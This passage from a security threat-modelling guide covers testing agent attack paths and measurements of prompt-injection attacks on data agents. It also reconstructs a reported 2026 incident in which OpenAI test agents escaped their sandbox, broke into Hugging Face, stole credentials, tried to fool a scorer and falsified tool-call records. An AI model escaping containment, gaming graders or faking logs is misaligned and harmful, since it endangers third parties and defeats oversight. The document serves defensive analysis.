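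Detection comes third because it usually starts after the first harmful step. The booking theft can finish within a single turn, before anyone reads an alert. Detection can still limit repeated theft, and the team can use logs to identify which credentials to revoke. Mandiant suggests looking for unusual sequences of tool calls, such as database access followed immediately by a call to an outside service, and for sudden changes in the ratio of input to output text.

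At the booking company, the first of these alerts would go off constantly, because looking up a booking and then emailing the customer is the assistant's normal job. A more useful alert would go off when the assistant reads one customer's records and sends the reply to another. Once the software can detect this mismatch reliably, it can block the message instead of reporting it afterwards.

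## Testing the threat model against measurements and a recorded incident

A threat model predicts which systems an attack or error can reach and where a control will stop it. A team can test these predictions on its own system and compare its assumptions with published measurements and incidents.

### Testing a predicted path

The tester needs harmless material that is easy to recognise wherever it turns up in order to follow a path. The booking company's developer could copy the database, add an invented customer with a unique phrase in the notes field, and email the assistant a document that asks for that customer's booking. If the phrase appears in the reply, the path from the mailbox to an outsider is open. The developer could also leave a fake credential in the settings file that opens nothing but raises an alert when anyone tries it. This would show whether the assistant looks for another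 login after the database refuses a command.

When an attempted theft fails, the tester can't tell from the failure alone which part of the path stopped it. The tester should also test each boundary separately by making the harmful tool call directly under the assistant's account, without the model. One or two attempts are enough to confirm that a read-only login refuses writes.

Testing the model itself takes many more attempts because its behaviour varies. If an injected instruction fails in all of *n* independent runs, the true success rate could still (with 95% confidence) be as high as about

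3 / *n*.

Sixty failures in a row leave room for a success rate of 5%, which is plenty for an attacker who can keep sending emails.

Each test also needs a companion request that should succeed, such as a customer's question about his own booking. If that question gets no answer, the assistant may have lost its database connection, so a failed theft doesn't show whether the controls work.

For each run, the tester records every system the marker reached, the account behind each step and the log entries it left. The tester then compares the result with the map:

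| The map shows | The marker | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| An open path | Arrives | Add a control and repeat the test |
| An open path | Stops | Find out what stopped it; keep the path on the map unless it was a control the team maintains |
| A blocked path | Arrives | Treat the control as failed |
| No path | Arrives | Add the missing link and look for others like it |

Testers should use separate accounts, get permission from the owners of any outside system, and set an outer limit that the agent cannot change. The intrusion described below began as a security test.

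### Attacks on six data agents

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far attacks spread in agents that answer questions by querying databases and running code. They tested four open-source systems (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones (Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent). The attackers could upload data or send prompts, but could not alter the model, the software or the access rules.

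The researchers developed 14 attack techniques to hijack the agent, mislead it into a wrong answer, or drain its computing resources. They wrote 25 versions of each technique, which gave 350 attacks. They also repeated all 350 on DB-GPT with three other models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

The study rates each hijack attempt on a five-level "blast radius" scale, according to its furthest effect. The table shows the results for the 150 hijack attempts on each open-source system.

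| Furthest effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | 76.0% | 59.3% | 63.3–76.7% |
| 1: one response | 6.7% | 10.7% | 3.3–12.7% |
| 2: later turns of the session | 8.0% | 18.7% | 17.3–19.3% |
| 3: the agent's own container or sandbox | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| 4: the host computer, the network or files outside the workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% | 2.7–4.7% |

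DB-GPT was the easiest system to hijack, but attacks travelled furthest through DataInterpreter. Of the 150 attempts on DB-GPT, 61 succeeded, and none got past its sandbox. Only 36 succeeded against DataInterpreter, but 14 of those reached the host computer or beyond. A team that measured only success rates would have preferred DataInterpreter, even though its rate was low partly because it often failed to connect to the database, so many attacks never reached their target. A companion request would have exposed this connection fault.

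The scale is narrower than the blast radius on a map of connections because it doesn't count the systems affected. A single reply that disclosed every customer's record could rate only 1. A tester should therefore record the names of the systems reached as well as the level.

It also leaves out the draining attacks, which can affect everyone who shares a database. On LAMBDA, requests designed to trigger resource-intensive queries took on average 46 times as long as normal requests. Eight of the 25 requests ran past the 30-minute limit, including one that combined every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a running query. These results make the predicted overload of the booking company's database more credible, although the booking assistant runs different software.

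The commercial systems resisted hijacking better than they resisted false information. Databricks blocked every attempt for five of the six hijack techniques and 96% for the sixth. But a false rule planted in a document misled Databricks in 80% of tests and BigQuery in 84%. The agents had no fixed rule for whether to trust a document over a database field, so they often accepted the attacker's version. The researchers gave BigQuery the documents as plain text, which bypassed its extraction step. The commercial figures are also less certain because the services don't expose all the data that the study's definitions of success rely on.

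A test that tried one request at a time would miss two techniques. In one, the attacker fills a long session with harmless work until the agent stops applying a rule it followed at the start. This succeeded in 24% of tests on BigQuery and in none on Databricks. In the other, the attacker combines permitted answers. If only one taxpayer lives in the North region, subtracting the total tax without North from the total for all regions reveals what that person paid. A tester should therefore repeat important tests late in a session and check what several answers disclose together.

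Upgrading the model can make a system less vulnerable to one kind of attack and more vulnerable to another. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.2 in DB-GPT, the success rate fell from 68% to 16% for attacks that planted program code but rose from 24% to 48% for attacks that planted database commands. The exact rates matter less than this pattern, because each is based on only 25 attacks and newer models have since replaced both models.

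### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other organisations. Both companies published accounts of the incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and transcripts in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

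These accounts are not fully independent. METR's findings informed OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free in its analysis. It delegated much of that analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model trained for persistence did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block work on exploits. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. As in Irregular's simulated office, agents that couldn't do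 the job properly looked for a way around it.

METR counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who believed that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It faced a capable attacker because of a malfunction at OpenAI.

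### From the test environment to the internet

The test containers had no direct internet connection. They installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally and that could fetch packages from outside. The containers shared one login for it. Agents used the service to leave notes for one another, and they exploited flaws in it to send their own requests to the internet.

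On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the machine running its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package service.

A map would have shown this path only if the analyst had drawn the service as a process with its own connections. If the service is drawn as a data store of packages, the path appears to end there. With its connections drawn, the internet is two steps from a test container, and so is every other agent that can read from and write to the service. The catalogues' entries on lateral movement and communication between agents would have helped the analyst ask useful questions, but they could not have shown which connections the service had. An attack graph built only from known vulnerabilities would have stopped at the service, because the agents used flaws that nobody had reported.

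The score depends on how capable the analyst thinks the agents are. Finding an unknown flaw takes high skill. If existing controls also make success unlikely, a high-impact harm scores 3 under MATRA's rules for an attacker of moderate capability and 6 for one of high capability. OpenAI had good reason to choose the higher capability rating because it was testing these models on their ability to find such flaws.

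Once outside, the agents found a computing environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open, and they used it as a base from 9 July. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, says that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there without logging in, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

No analyst at OpenAI or Hugging Face could have named that customer in advance, but a map can still include one box for "outside servers that run strangers' code", connected to anything with open internet access. A list of approved domains would have been a weak barrier here, for the same reason it failed in Mandiant's repository test.

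### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face processes datasets that its users upload. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's processing software disclose its settings, including production credentials. Later that day, an agent ran commands on a worker, a running copy of that software.

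OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production workers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes the entry through one worker but gives no total, so the figure comes from OpenAI's reconstruction. One machine can run several workers, so fewer than 41 machines may have been affected.

An ordinary data flow diagram would have shown this link, because files from strangers cross a trust boundary into a process. A STRIDE analysis would have identified elevation of privilege as a threat at the worker, and the large number of people who can upload a dataset would have raised its score. The link needed no prompt injection, because the processing software treated part of a dataset as instructions.

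The map would also have needed arrows for credentials, like those from the booking company's settings file. The agents collected keys for cloud services, code repositories and the company's virtual private network (VPN), which gives outside devices access to internal systems. Narrow permissions helped in one case, when a GPT-5.6 agent obtained a production machine's temporary credentials. The credentials covered little beyond that machine, and Hugging Face's systems refused the agent's broader requests. Another agent read the secret of a tool that managed access to clusters (groups of machines run as one system) and found about 54 destinations listed there.

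The agents had administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after the first command on a worker. On 12 July, they connected the outside Modal environment to Hugging Face's VPN, which gave a machine on the public internet access to internal code. They copied four private code repositories. On 13 July, they changed a private repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged it.

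Accounts differ on what else they read. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's July report said the only customer content accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's August report also lists ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset and private archives from CyberGym, another security benchmark, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. The two lists may overlap. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

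The table gives a control that could have broken each link, together with the details that an analyst could not reasonably have predicted.

| Link | Control | What only hindsight supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment → package service | A separate, read-only set of packages for each run | The particular flaws |
| Package service → outside hosting | A firewall around the service that the service cannot change | Which outside server the agents would find |
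| Uploaded dataset → worker | Processing in isolation, with no credentials present | Which features of a dataset could run code |
| Worker → credentials | A narrow account for each worker, with shared secrets out of reach | Which secret would open the most systems |
| Credentials → clusters and code | Separate approval for new VPN devices and powerful workloads | The order in which the agents tried the routes |

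The agents found several previously unknown flaws, so any one of these controls might also have failed. OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several independent controls, but it is easy to overestimate how independent controls are. In a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The same day, agents running a different model regained administrator access to the package service with key material that earlier agents had left in its cache. Stopping an agent is therefore not enough if other agents can still read what it saved.

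### Warning signs and hindsight

OpenAI had seen parts of the path before July.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents leave and find notes in the package service; one uses an exposed Hugging Face credential | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access | No shutdown reported |
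| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access, and a monitoring tool reports network scanning | Responders trace the scanning to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails, and responders find that someone has taken it over | OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it without the shared login |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | None until the alert of 19 July |

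The activity in May may have gone further than OpenAI's report suggests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* relays Reuters interviews with Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher. He found evidence that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send unusual files to the company's servers from 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that this led to a breach. OpenAI says it had disclosed the 13 May event.

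The important alerts are easy to pick out after the attack. Nobody has published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't judge whether the note of 12 May should have stopped the tests. The decision on 27 June is harder to defend, because the responders already knew that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI says the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

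The July repair closed the known flaws but left the service with a route to the internet. Agents got out through it again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. An analyst working from the map would have asked why the tests needed that connection, and could have asked without knowing the next flaw.

Still, a map drawn after the event is a weak test of the method, because the analyst already knows where the path leads and the map would also contain many open paths that nobody used. A stronger test would compare incidents with maps that the teams had dated and saved beforehand.

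### An ordinary breach or a new threat?

Some security specialists see little new in the attack path. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the operator's speed and autonomy were new. It says that once the agents could run code, they advanced mainly through exposed service credentials, and that the remedies remain the same: narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts.

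OpenAI calls that difference a "dramatic shift" and tells organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. It has an interest in this view, since missed alerts look more forgivable if the event was unprecedented. But it also says that groups of agents do not change the basic rules of intrusions, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

The attack was slower than the reports make it sound. In the timeline Schneier quotes, the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed took place over about 108 hours. This is an average of fewer than three actions a minute, which an ordinary script can easily exceed. The last action came about 46 hours after the first command on a worker, so monitoring at human speed could have limited the attack. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that serious signals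 reach a responder within minutes on any day.

The number of agents and the way they shared discoveries changed more. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.995<sup>700</sup> = 97%.

Without communication, only three or four of the 700 agents would be expected to benefit, but a shared message board lets all of them use a single agent's discovery. METR also found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others. A score based on one agent's chance of success would not include these effects, so the analyst should treat agents that can exchange information as a single attacker with many attempts.

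Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the effect. A hostile operator with the same access could have run them for real, so the impact rating should not depend on how gently these agents behaved.

SANS is therefore right about the controls and the map, which needs no new kind of arrow for this case. OpenAI's argument applies to the likelihood ratings. A team that rated a path as unlikely because it required a patient expert and a previously unknown flaw should rate it again. The incident is little guide to how often agents in ordinary use would behave like this, since OpenAI had removed safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, production settings reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

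### Criteria for an adequate threat model

No threat model can list every flaw, but a team can check whether its model meets the following criteria. The last column applies them to the booking company's default setup.

| Criterion | Evidence | Booking company |
|---|---|---|
| Every connection has an owner | A named person can explain it, change it and switch it off | The developer owns them all but may not know that Telegram fetches images |
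| Every path to a severe harm has a control outside the AI component | Other software, or a person with accurate information, can stop the action | No; the production login lies in the assistant's workspace |
| The team has tested the predicted paths | Dated results, each with a marker and a companion request | None described |
| Logs follow actions across systems | The team can trace an action back to the message that caused it | No; the database log shows only the production account |
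| Changes trigger a review | Nobody can release the change until someone has checked the map | None described |

An owner needs the authority to act on a warning. The owner of a connection between two teams' systems, such as the one between OpenAI's tests and its package service, should be able to stop the traffic even if that interrupts the other team's work.

Logs should record the original request, the agent, the model version, the account and an identifier that stays the same across systems. When an incident spans companies, investigators usually have to match credentials and addresses instead. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The connection became clear only on 20 July, when OpenAI reported stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack.

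The agent must not be able to change the logs. METR found false records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. A team should also keep records on the receiving system, such as the database's own log of the commands it ran.

A new tool, credential, data source or model version should trigger a review because each can open a path or change how likely it is to work. The reviewer recalculates what the agent can reach, rescores the affected paths and repeats their tests. A new model version may leave the map unchanged, but the tests on DB-GPT show why the old success rates no longer apply. An incident should trigger the same review before the system restarts, covering the connection the attack used as well as the flaw the team has just repaired.
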